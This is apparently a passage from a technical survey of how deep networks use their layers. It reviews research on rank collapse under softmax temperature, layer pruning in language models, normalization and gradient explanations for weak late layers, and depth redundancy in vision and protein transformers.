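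| Temperature | Effective depth, 99% threshold (%) | OOD accuracy lost after the best layer (%) | Rank of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 37 | 99 |
| 100 | 72 | 49 | 90 |
| 200 | 72 | 50 | 61 |

A high temperature forces the network to produce larger scores, which are the product of the last layer's weights and its input features. The weights and the features can each be described by perpendicular directions (singular vectors), each with a strength (its singular value). Suppose both have strength 3 along one direction and 1 along another. If the strong directions line up, the product has strengths 9 and 1, and an overall size of √82 ≈ 9.1. If each strong direction lines up with a weak one, the strengths are 3 and 3, and the size is only √18 ≈ 4.2. Aligning the strong directions therefore makes the scores larger without larger weights, but it also makes them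 much stronger in one direction than in the other.

Masarczyk and colleagues looked for this alignment by comparing the 15 strongest directions of each layer's weights with those of its input. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, training at a high temperature aligned them early, while ordinary training barely aligned them. The strongest direction aligned first and grew alone until about epoch 8, when two more began to grow. As these few directions outgrew the rest, the numerical rank collapsed. The rank of the gradients collapsed with it, which cannot exceed the rank of the features entering a layer.

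A classifier with so few directions can still separate many classes. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that scores of rank two can separate any number of classes if the scores are large enough. With 100 classes spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, so the correct class's score exceeds its neighbour's by only 0.002 times the scale of the scores. A gap of 5 would need a scale of about 2,500. None of the trained networks came near this extreme.

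Two tests with fully connected networks support the claim that the size of the starting scores is the cause. Smaller starting weights gave smaller scores and a lower final rank. When Masarczyk and colleagues adjusted the temperature so that differently initialized networks started with scores of equal size, the networks ended at nearly the same rank. Layer normalization, which rescales the features of each image, prevented the collapse even when the scores started small.

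VGG-19 allows a test in the opposite direction because its starting scores are orders of magnitude smaller than a ResNet's. Its effective depth on CIFAR-10 was only 47% under ordinary training, and raising the temperature hardly changed it. When Masarczyk and colleagues lowered the temperature to match the starting scores of ResNet-18, the collapse weakened or moved to later layers. The two networks still learned different solutions, so the starting scores explain only part of VGG-19's tunnel.

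Temperature also changes the size of the training steps, which complicates the comparison. Dividing the scores by T divides the gradient by T, so a network trained at T = 100 initially takes steps a hundred times smaller than one trained at T = 1. Masarczyk and colleagues kept the learning rate the same outside ImageNet. The experiments on starting weights kept the temperature at 1, which makes a pure learning-rate effect less likely.

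The compressed features can also help detect unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, high-temperature training raised a detection method's score for identifying CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar from 62 to 76, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the same trade-off between the layers of a single VGG. More collapsed layers detected unfamiliar images better (a correlation of 0.77) but transferred worse to new tasks (−0.60).

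They used this to control where the compression happens. In the main part of the network, they weakened collapse by adding a loss penalty that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. After the main part, they attached a small module with fixed weights that encourages collapse, and used that module for detection. The penalty's effect is further evidence that the training objective produces the compression.

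### Why ordinary ResNets had no idle layers here

In *Unpacking Softmax*, every ordinary ResNet had an effective depth of 100%, while in the 2023 study by many of the same researchers, ResNet-34 had tunnels on all three datasets. The most obvious difference is the threshold, which was 95% or 98% of final accuracy in 2023 and 99% in 2025. Suppose a ten-layer network is 94% accurate and its probes score 60, 75, 85, 90, 92, 92.8, 93, 93, 93 and 94%. The probes reach the 95% threshold at layer 4, the 98% threshold at layer 6 and the 99% threshold only at layer 10, so the network has a tunnel under either 2023 threshold but not under the 2025 one.

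| Threshold | Accuracy required (%) | First layer to reach it | Effective depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of final | 89.3 | 4 | 40 |
| 98% of final | 92.1 | 6 | 60 |
| 99% of final | 93.1 | 10 | 100 |

Layers 7 to 9 add nothing in this example, but by the 99% rule the network uses its whole depth. The rule misses a flat stretch just below the threshold, and a probe that does slightly worse than the network's own classifier can be enough to put the stretch there. The 2025 probes used at most 10,000 features per layer, which makes such a shortfall more likely in large layers.

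The architecture probably differed too. For CIFAR, the 2025 networks had 3 × 3 filters in the first layer instead of 7 × 7, with no pooling after it. Richter and colleagues had removed the tail from ResNet18 and ResNet34 with much the same change. The 2023 networks probably kept the usual first layers, because their tunnels began about where the border rule predicts for that design. The probes were also at different points, after the activation function in 2025 and before the residual addition in 2023.

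A network with an effective depth of 100% can still have a tunnel in the transfer sense. The ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost 29% of its best OOD accuracy by the last layer, which Harun and colleagues would class as a strong tunnel. *Unpacking Softmax* uses the same threshold and probes for both kinds of training, though, so the effect of small starting scores does not depend on these choices the way comparisons between the studies do.

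### Rewarding early answers

A more direct way to shorten the useful part of a network is to penalise wrong answers at intermediate layers. Püttschneider, Heilig and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training*, did this with networks of 54 residual blocks, the same number as in the 110-layer ResNet of He and colleagues. The features entering each block pass through the remaining skip connections and a final classifier, which gives an intermediate prediction ŷₖ. Training minimises

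𝓛(ŷ) + γ Σ 𝓛(ŷₖ),

where ŷ is the final prediction and γ = 0.02. The 54 intermediate losses together weigh 1.08, about as much as the final one.

If all blocks after some point output zero, the prediction stays the same from there on. The training objective is therefore lowest when the network reaches a low loss early and changes nothing afterwards, and weight decay then shrinks the weights of the later blocks. Püttschneider and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a bound on the training objective. A deep network can always copy a shallower one and set its other blocks to zero, so its best objective is no higher than the shallower network's. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights, and it covers only the training images.

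The table shows test accuracy (%) for full networks and for their first 12 blocks. The constant-width networks have the same number of channels in every block, while the standard network has 16, 32 and 64 channels in its three stages.

| Network | CIFAR-10, constant width | CIFAR-100, constant width | CIFAR-10, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 blocks, ordinary training | 93.05 | 71.94 | 93.28 |
| 12 blocks, ordinary training | 91.43 | 68.77 | 85.93 |
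| 54 blocks, intermediate losses | 91.64 | 69.18 | 92.91 |
| The same, cut to 12 blocks | 91.26 | 66.66 | 78.64 |

In the constant-width network on CIFAR-10, removing 42 blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.38 points, but training with intermediate losses had already lowered it by 1.41 points. The shortened network was slightly worse than one trained with 12 blocks from the start. Under ordinary training, the 42 extra blocks had raised accuracy by 1.62 points, so the intermediate losses mostly made slightly useful blocks idle rather than revealing blocks that were already idle.

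In the standard network, the first 12 blocks all lie in the 16-channel stage, so cutting the network after them removes the wider stages and lowers accuracy by 14 points. Accuracy levelled off within a stage and rose again at the start of the next. Blocks at the end of a stage can thus be underused even in the middle of a network, and Veit and colleagues could also delete blocks there.

Other penalties act on the blocks. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes penalising the squared size of each block's output, which would push late blocks towards copying their input. *One Model, Many Depths* (Rout, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the difference between each layer's update and the average update over all layers. If every layer adds the same vector, repeating the last update can replace a missing layer.

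They compared this with LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training. The table gives accuracy (%) for vision transformers with six layers.

| Dataset | Layers dropped | Ordinary training | LayerDrop | Equal-update penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 99.06 | 98.96 | 98.90 |
| MNIST | 4 | 47.22 | 67.49 | 93.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 42.26 | 43.46 | 45.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 37.89 | 41.01 | 40.09 |
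| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 11.92 | 18.36 | 23.27 |

On MNIST, two layers plus extrapolation nearly matched the whole network, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy roughly halved. With a much stronger penalty, a 12-layer network trained to sharpen blurred digits gave nearly the same output at every depth, and that output was far worse than an ordinary network's. Layers may therefore be easy to drop because the objective stopped the network from using them, rather than because the task needed few layers.

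Shortening a network during training gives a different kind of evidence, since it leaves the loss unchanged. Sciandra and colleagues cut off the late layers once the layers' roles had settled, which took between 7.9% and 52% of the training epochs. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the cuts removed 35.2% to 94.2% of the parameters with little drop in accuracy. Cutting too late sometimes lowered accuracy, probably because the new classifier had too little time to train. In their fully connected networks, the cut fell at the same layer on every dataset, which suggests that the network's design mattered more than the task. Repeating the training with a different random seed could move the cut by a layer.

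### Whether depth itself favours compression

These interventions show that training conditions can create or weaken compression, but they don't explain why depth makes it worse. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) offers an answer for a simplified network, a chain of weight matrices with no activation functions, trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. The features entering the chain can take any value.

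Suppose the chain multiplies L + 1 matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 1 spread equally over the same r directions. Every nonzero singular value is then 1/√r, and the product has norm r^(−L/2). With ten classes, neural collapse uses nine directions, so for L = 4 the product has norm 1/81. A solution with three directions has norm 1/9, so weights of the same size give scores nine times as large, and this advantage grows exponentially with depth. Once the answers are right, larger scores lower the loss. Garrod and colleagues prove that with at least three of these layers and four classes, neural collapse is no longer the best solution, and in their experiments the rank of the scores fell as they added layers.

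In the theory, the early stage of this process occurs because large singular values grow faster than small ones, which resembles what Masarczyk and colleagues measured in real networks. The theory has no images or convolutions, so it supports the view that depth and the training objective are enough to produce compression. It does not cover how many layers a network needs before the classes are separable, which determines where a tunnel starts.

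Residual networks may behave differently. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for deep residual networks and transformers with layer normalization and weight regularization are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to exact collapse as depth grows. This is ordinary neural collapse, without the further loss of rank found in the linear chain. Like the bound for intermediate losses, the result describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach.

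Garrod and colleagues also found an opposite effect in randomly initialized networks, where greater width steered early training towards higher-rank solutions. Masarczyk and colleagues likewise note that wider layers start with larger scores. The 2023 tunnel experiments do not obviously agree, since VGG networks with a quarter of the usual channels had slightly shorter tunnels. Those narrow networks may have needed an extra layer to separate the classes, in which case width affects where the tunnel starts and the rank inside it in different ways.

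## Transformers whose later layers change little

Most of the networks discussed so far have been convolutional image classifiers. Transformers, which today's language models use, also contain long runs of layers that researchers can delete with little loss in performance, and these runs also tend to lie in the second half of the network. The size of the loss depends heavily on the test, and part of the apparent redundancy comes from the way a transformer adds its layers' outputs together.

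### A layer and its residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. As in the vision transformers described earlier, each layer adds the outputs of an attention module and then a feedforward network to this list, the residual stream. In a language model, attention can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If h is a token's list before the layer, then

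ĥ = h + attention(norm(h)),

h′ = ĥ + feedforward(norm(ĥ)),

where norm rescales a list to a standard size. After the last layer, a final classifier turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Engineers call this design pre-normalization, because each module normalizes its input and the stream itself stays unnormalized.

Each transformer layer is a residual block, so deleting it means passing its input on unchanged. The residual stream keeps the same width throughout, so a language model has no counterpart to the downsampling blocks that were hardest to remove from ResNets. Each token's stream is used both to predict the next token and to supply information that later tokens receive through attention. A layer can matter for one use and hardly at all for the other.

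### Cutting layers out of language models

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted whole runs of layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. To choose a run, they compared the stream x entering it with the stream y leaving it, both at the last token of a text, using the angular distance

d = arccos(x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)) / π.

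A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of 0.10, and perpendicular streams give 0.5. The researchers removed the run of layers with the smallest distance, then usually fine-tuned the shortened model briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to about 25%, the rate for guessing. The drop came after 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2 70B could lose about 40 of its 80 layers before accuracy dropped.

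In the fine-tuned models, the loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and smoothly as layers were removed, without the sudden change seen in multiple-choice accuracy. The two results are compatible because the answer to a multiple-choice question changes only when one option overtakes another. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant while the damage steadily increases, then drop sharply when a few more layers are removed.

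Any amount of pruning lowered scores on two other tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (picking the most sensible continuation of a short text). Gromov and colleagues infer that the early layers store knowledge and the later ones do higher-level computation, such as mathematical reasoning. They also found that searching for the most similar run of layers was almost unnecessary, because removing layers from the end, except for the very last one, did nearly as well after fine-tuning.

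Fine-tuning after deletion mixes two tests, deletion and retraining, which can give very different results. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026) report both in *CascadeFormer* for a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion weights. They deleted the layers that had the smallest gradients during training, without fine-tuning afterward, and separately trained shorter models from scratch. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The two columns appear to come from separate evaluations, since their starting values differ slightly.

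| Layers left | Deleted from the trained model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.94 | 17.69 |
| 15 | 19.85 | 17.84 |
| 14 | 23.23 | 18.00 |
| 12 | 59.79 | 18.82 |

Retraining the model without its last four layers raised perplexity by about one point, while deleting them without retraining tripled it. Deletion also lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 39% to 33%, a much smaller decline than the tripled perplexity suggests.

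### What the second half of the layers does

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) analyzes the residual stream, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and usually on ten GSM8K problems. The researchers first divided the size of each layer's output by the size of the stream it joins. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

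The direction of the layers' outputs changed at the same place, halfway through the network. A layer whose output has a negative cosine similarity with the residual stream erases some of what is already there, while one with a positive cosine similarity strengthens it. Apart from an early stretch, most layers in the first half erased existing content, and those in the second half strengthened it.

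They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed, relative to its usual size. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts so that a layer needed only rarely would still show up. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers thus seem to be useful for the prediction without building on one another.

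A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those tokens, except for some layers at the very top. Late layers apparently adjust the prediction for the current token and compute little that later tokens use.

A third measurement, the logit lens, is consistent with this. It applies the network's final classifier to the stream at an earlier layer to get an early prediction. These early predictions began to approach the final one at about the layer where the outputs shrank and changed direction. This resembles Greff and colleagues' proposal that successive ResNet blocks refine a shared estimate.

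Depth still appears to be useful. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 language models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, even after controlling for other measures of scale.

### Model size, training and harder questions

If extra layers allow longer chains of reasoning, a harder problem should keep more of them busy. Csordás and colleagues summarised each layer's effect on later tokens as an importance eₗ and computed a depth score,

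d = Σ l eₗ / Σ eₗ.

The score is higher when later layers matter more. For example, it is 2 for four layers with importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 3 when the order is reversed. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each difficulty level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small effect.

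They also tested whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one does not. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to that of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more steps. If the additional layers did something new, the small model's features should have predicted their activations poorly.

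In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and compared each base model with a version that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The tasks were HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students. Two of their three measures of effective depth are the layer where the cosine between the layers' outputs and the stream turns positive, and the layer where the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the logit lens's prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The table gives both as a percentage of all layers.

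| Model | Layers | Cosine, HellaSwag | Cosine, AIME | KL, HellaSwag | KL, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 28 | 61 | 61 | 75 | 86 |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 28 | 64 | 64 | 75 | 89 |
| 7B, base | 28 | 61 | 61 | 86 | 86 |
| 7B, long reasoning | 28 | 61 | 61 | 89 | 89 |
| 14B, base | 48 | 58 | 65 | 85 | 90 |
| 14B, long reasoning | 48 | 56 | 65 | 85 | 88 |
| 32B, base | 64 | 69 | 73 | 95 | 94 |
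| 32B, long reasoning | 64 | 67 | 73 | 92 | 91 |

Training for long reasoning made almost no difference, so those models probably answer better because they write more steps, not because they do more computation per token. Model size and task difficulty had small effects at most, and these were mostly increases. But the two definitions disagree by 11 to 29 points for the same model and task, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The KL measure gave 7% for the long-reasoning 1.5B model on GSM8K, a result not included in the table.

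Averages over a whole task can also hide differences between tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked individual predictions through the layers of four language models. They used a trained readout at each layer because the plain logit lens is unreliable in early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer, and later layers changed roughly 80% of those early predictions. Predictions of function words such as "the" and "of" settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question took several tokens, the prediction of the first token settled in a later layer than the rest.

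This is the language-model counterpart of prediction depth in image classifiers, where predictions for easy images settled early. It is compatible with the flat depth scores, because the layer where a prediction becomes readable need not be the last layer the computation requires. Gupta and colleagues also found that on multiple-choice questions the models gathered the valid options in the first half of their layers and chose among them in the second. This makes it hard to explain how Llama-2 models could lose half their layers without losing accuracy on MMLU, unless the brief fine-tuning moved that choice to earlier layers.

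The training objective may partly explain why models use a fixed amount of depth. Language models learn to predict every token, including the unpredictable wording of questions. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The answer-only models used more of their layers on the answer. All these small models, which were trained from scratch, also used more depth for later calculation steps, but most examples from the fine-tuned Llama model did not show this pattern.

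### Damage that depends on the task and the scoring

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, deleting middle and late layers also lowered the score substantially.

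One reason may be that small errors accumulate in written answers. Suppose deleting a layer gives each token a 0.5% chance of going fatally wrong. The score on a single-token test would barely change, but a 200-token solution would have only a 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding a fatal error. Scoring generated answers therefore detects damage that multiple-choice scoring misses, but a large drop in score doesn't necessarily mean that the layer did much reasoning.

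The effect of deleting a layer also depended on the task. On HellaSwag, deleting an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while deleting a middle or late one had almost no effect. On a task that required the model to look up a stored value, only the first few layers were essential, and deleting one of them lowered accuracy by up to 80 points. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points in the worst cases, and layers 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer) were among the layers whose deletion caused substantial drops. Within layer 35, removing certain single attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) lowered accuracy by up to about 60 points, while most of the other heads were dispensable.

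This result seems to conflict with Gromov and colleagues' finding that any pruning hurt performance on HellaSwag. But they removed several layers at once, and the ResNet experiments showed that removing layers together can hurt performance even when removing any one of them does not. The GSM8K results also don't fit a simple division in which early layers store knowledge and late layers reason. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning, Song and colleagues found the largest drops in the early and middle layers. A few layers, some of them late, seem to matter greatly for mathematics, and the rest much less.

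### Normalization as the cause

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, found that nearly half the layers in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families were less effective than expected. They attribute this to pre-normalization, because in their analysis it lets the variance of the residual stream grow exponentially with depth.

Even slow growth of the residual stream weakens the late layers, as in De and Smith's calculation for ResNets. If every layer adds an unrelated update of length 1, the stream's length grows as the square root of the number of layers. Layer 5 then adds to a stream of length 2 and can turn it by about 27 degrees, while layer 65 adds to a stream of length 8 and can turn it by only 7. Late layers also respond less to changes in their input, because normalization divides the input by its length. They therefore pass their input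 on almost unchanged. Training could compensate by enlarging the late layers' weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalized input of layer l by √l. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* reports that models with 130 million to 7 billion weights pretrained clearly better with this scaling than with ordinary pre-normalization, and that the gain persisted after fine-tuning.

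Other groups have found stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedy. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32. The variance at the last layer rose with depth, and the layers of deeper models scored worse on measures of usefulness and redundancy. It also shows that gradients can stay stable in size while this happens, so the problem differs from vanishing gradients.

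*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling with three measures of depth use and found no visible benefit, because the method concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more, at both 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, including when combined with LayerNorm Scaling. Scaling may still lower the loss, but these results cast doubt on the claim that it does so by making more use of late layers.

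*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate for each method. Pre-normalization improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Only DeepNet, a design for very deep transformers, and the paper's own method improved at every depth. Normalization limits how deep a transformer can usefully go, but the limit for ordinary pre-normalization was well beyond the 32 to 80 layers of the models in the pruning studies.

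### Unequal gradients for early and late layers

A different account starts from the gradient. In a residual network, the gradient at the input of block l is the gradient at its output plus a term that passes back through the block's own layers:

gₗ = gₗ₊₁ + Jₗᵀ gₗ₊₁.

Repeating this to the end of a network of N blocks gives

gₗ = g_end + Jₗᵀ gₗ₊₁ + Jₗ₊₁ᵀ gₗ₊₂ + ⋯ + J_Nᵀ g_end.

The sum has N − l + 2 terms, so in an eight-block network the first block receives nine terms and the last receives two. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the late layers learn less because their gradients combine fewer signals. This reverses the usual vanishing-gradient account, in which the early layers receive too little gradient. Their count also differs from the path view of Veit and colleagues, in which the number of paths doubles with every block.

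One study trained a 16-layer language model, a variant of it with extra losses at intermediate layers, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It recorded each layer's share of the total gradient during training and how much performance dropped when that layer was deleted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.62 in the ordinary language model, 0.83 in ResNet-50 and 0.99 in the variant, where the extra losses partly guarantee the result. These correlations alone can't show that larger gradients make a layer matter more, since layers that matter more to the answer would also tend to receive larger gradients.

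Ahmad and colleagues rescaled the gradients during training so that every layer received the same amount. The late layers did not become more important, and some lost importance, so the problem was not merely that their gradients were too small. In an eight-layer model, they also ran layers 5 to 8 two, three, three and five times in a row, respectively, with the same weights each time. Layer 8 then occupied five positions, which received 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 terms, for a total of 20. The totals for layers 5 to 8 rose from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20, and these layers became much more important, as measured by deleting them.

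The second result is weaker than it looks because repeating a layer changes more than the gradient. A layer that runs five times does five steps of computation, and deleting it presumably removes all five, so repetition would make the layer more important even if the gradient played no role. A cleaner test would vary the gradient's composition while still running each layer once. The evidence also covers only models with up to 1.2 billion weights.

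### Similarity that comes from adding layers up

Similar representations in neighbouring layers are part of the case for redundancy, and Gromov and colleagues used them to choose what to remove. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, asked how much similarity the running sum would produce on its own. They compared the streams after every pair of layers with CKA and combined the scores into one number,

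D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρₖ),

where L is the number of layers and ρₖ is the average CKA between layers k apart. D equals L if no two layers are alike and 1 if all of them are identical.

Now suppose that every layer adds something entirely unrelated to what the others add, with the same variance. The stream after layer l and the stream after a later layer m share the first l updates, and their CKA works out at l/m. Averaging over all pairs turns the denominator into (L + 1)/2, so

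D = 2L / (L + 1).

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and it stays below 2 at any depth. A network in which no layer duplicates another's computation would therefore appear to have fewer than two distinct layers.

They then computed D/L for trained models and for the same architectures with random weights.

| Model | Layers | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 16 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
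| Qwen3.5 2B | 24 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 40 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

The largest gap among the models compared was 0.018. The low values thus come mostly from the architecture, and Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking them as evidence that a model wastes its layers. The close match is partly forced, however, because D can't fall below 1 and accumulation keeps it near or below 2, which leaves little room for training to change it. Training still had some effect, as 15 of the 16 trained models scored 20% to 44% below the value for unrelated updates, mainly because their layers' updates were correlated.

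The random baseline undermines similarity between layers as evidence that they are idle, much as the few dominant images undermined the evidence from block structure in ResNets. The baseline does not affect the deletion results.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why extra layers help a little and each one is nearly dispensable. They fitted the loss of about 200 language models as a sum of terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In the Pythia models, the average angle by which a middle layer rotated the residual stream also shrank roughly as 1/L, and successive updates had little in common. They conclude that most layers act like an ensemble, making similar corrections with different errors that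 partly cancel.

If the depth term in the loss is c/L, where L is the number of layers, going from 20 to 40 layers lowers the loss by c/40, and going from 40 to 80 lowers it by only c/80. Adding one layer lowers the loss by about c/L², so an extra layer helps a sixteenth as much at 80 layers as at 20. Deleting a single late layer would then do little harm in a deep model even if training had worked perfectly.

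### Vision and protein models that break the pattern

Redundant layers can also occur early in a network. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, studied three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from sets of photographs. The part that combines the photographs has 48, 36 and 48 layers in the three models. They deleted every unbroken run of layers from this part, producing 3,018 shortened networks. In all three models, a broad region of early layers and a narrower region of late ones were dispensable, and deletions that included the layers between them did the most damage. This held for indoor and outdoor scenes and for measures of both camera position and shape.

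These "early" layers come after a separate pretrained image encoder, which the study left intact. They are early only in the combining part, so the pattern may reflect a strong encoder that leaves little for the next layers to do. The damage from deleting runs in both regions was close to the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, which was not true of the joint resets in ResNets. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues fitted linear corrections at the gaps on 100 scenes and could then remove up to 44% of the layers in the combining part with accuracy similar to the full models.

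Among image classifiers, tolerance to layer removal depends strongly on the model. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed the blocks whose output was most similar to their input. DINOv2, a 40-block network trained mostly without labels, lost less than 1% of its ImageNet accuracy when they removed 20% of its blocks without retraining. It kept 98.4% of its accuracy when they removed ten blocks, but only 83.7% when they removed just the attention modules of ten blocks, although this deletes less of the network. The two selections may have picked different blocks, or a block's feedforward network may reduce accuracy when it runs without the attention output it was trained with.

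Removing one block from ViT-Base, a 12-block vision transformer, lowered its accuracy by seven points, and removing four lowered it to 3.3%. DeiT-Base has the same architecture but a different training recipe, and it tolerated about twice as many removals before its accuracy collapsed. Depth therefore explains only part of why some models tolerate removals better than others.

DINOv3 seemed to have the least spare capacity. Its published version has no ImageNet classifier, so Viespoli and Nanni could test it only by fitting a new classifier for each of 12 other datasets after pruning. Under this procedure, pruned DINOv2 often matched or beat its unpruned version, but pruned DINOv3 was significantly worse than its unpruned version in every configuration they tested for significance. They suggest this is because DINOv3 was trained to imitate a much larger network, with about 7 billion weights,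 and may have had no capacity left over. This explanation is a guess based on a single network, and DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in having 24 blocks rather than 40.

The pattern also appears in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the skipping experiments on 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, and others fill in hidden ones anywhere in the sequence. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and in ESM2 this became clearer as the models grew from 35 million to 15 billion weights. Next-token prediction therefore does not explain the weak late layers. The models that fill in hidden positions also had a weak region among the early layers, as in the VGGT family, and in one of them, ESM3, the earliest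 layers were the weakest of all.

### What carries over to convolutional networks

The findings about running sums apply to any network with skip connections, including ResNets. Layers in these networks also receive unequal numbers of gradient terms, and the ResNet-50 result is direct evidence that this number correlates with a layer's importance in a convolutional network. Neither effect can explain the idle layers of a plain VGG network, which has no running sum and only one path for the gradient.

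Transformers provide little evidence about the border layer, because attention can reach distant parts of the input from the first layer on. Their weak late layers show that a network can have such layers for reasons unrelated to image size, but they don't contradict the experiments with enlarged images. Language models also have no close counterpart to compression into about as many directions as there are classes, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens, usually more than the residual stream has dimensions.

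Some of the tests don't transfer to image classifiers, which give only one answer and so have no later tokens that a layer could help predict and no long answer in which small errors can build up. The lesson about scoring does transfer. A convolutional layer that looks unnecessary by average accuracy on ten classes may still matter on a harder task. Many ResNet152 blocks, for example, were dispensable on CIFAR-10 but needed on ImageNet.

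The closest parallel to the contrast between ViT-Base and DeiT-Base comes from Gavrikov and colleagues, who found that the training recipe alone changed which layers were critical among fifty ResNet-50 networks.
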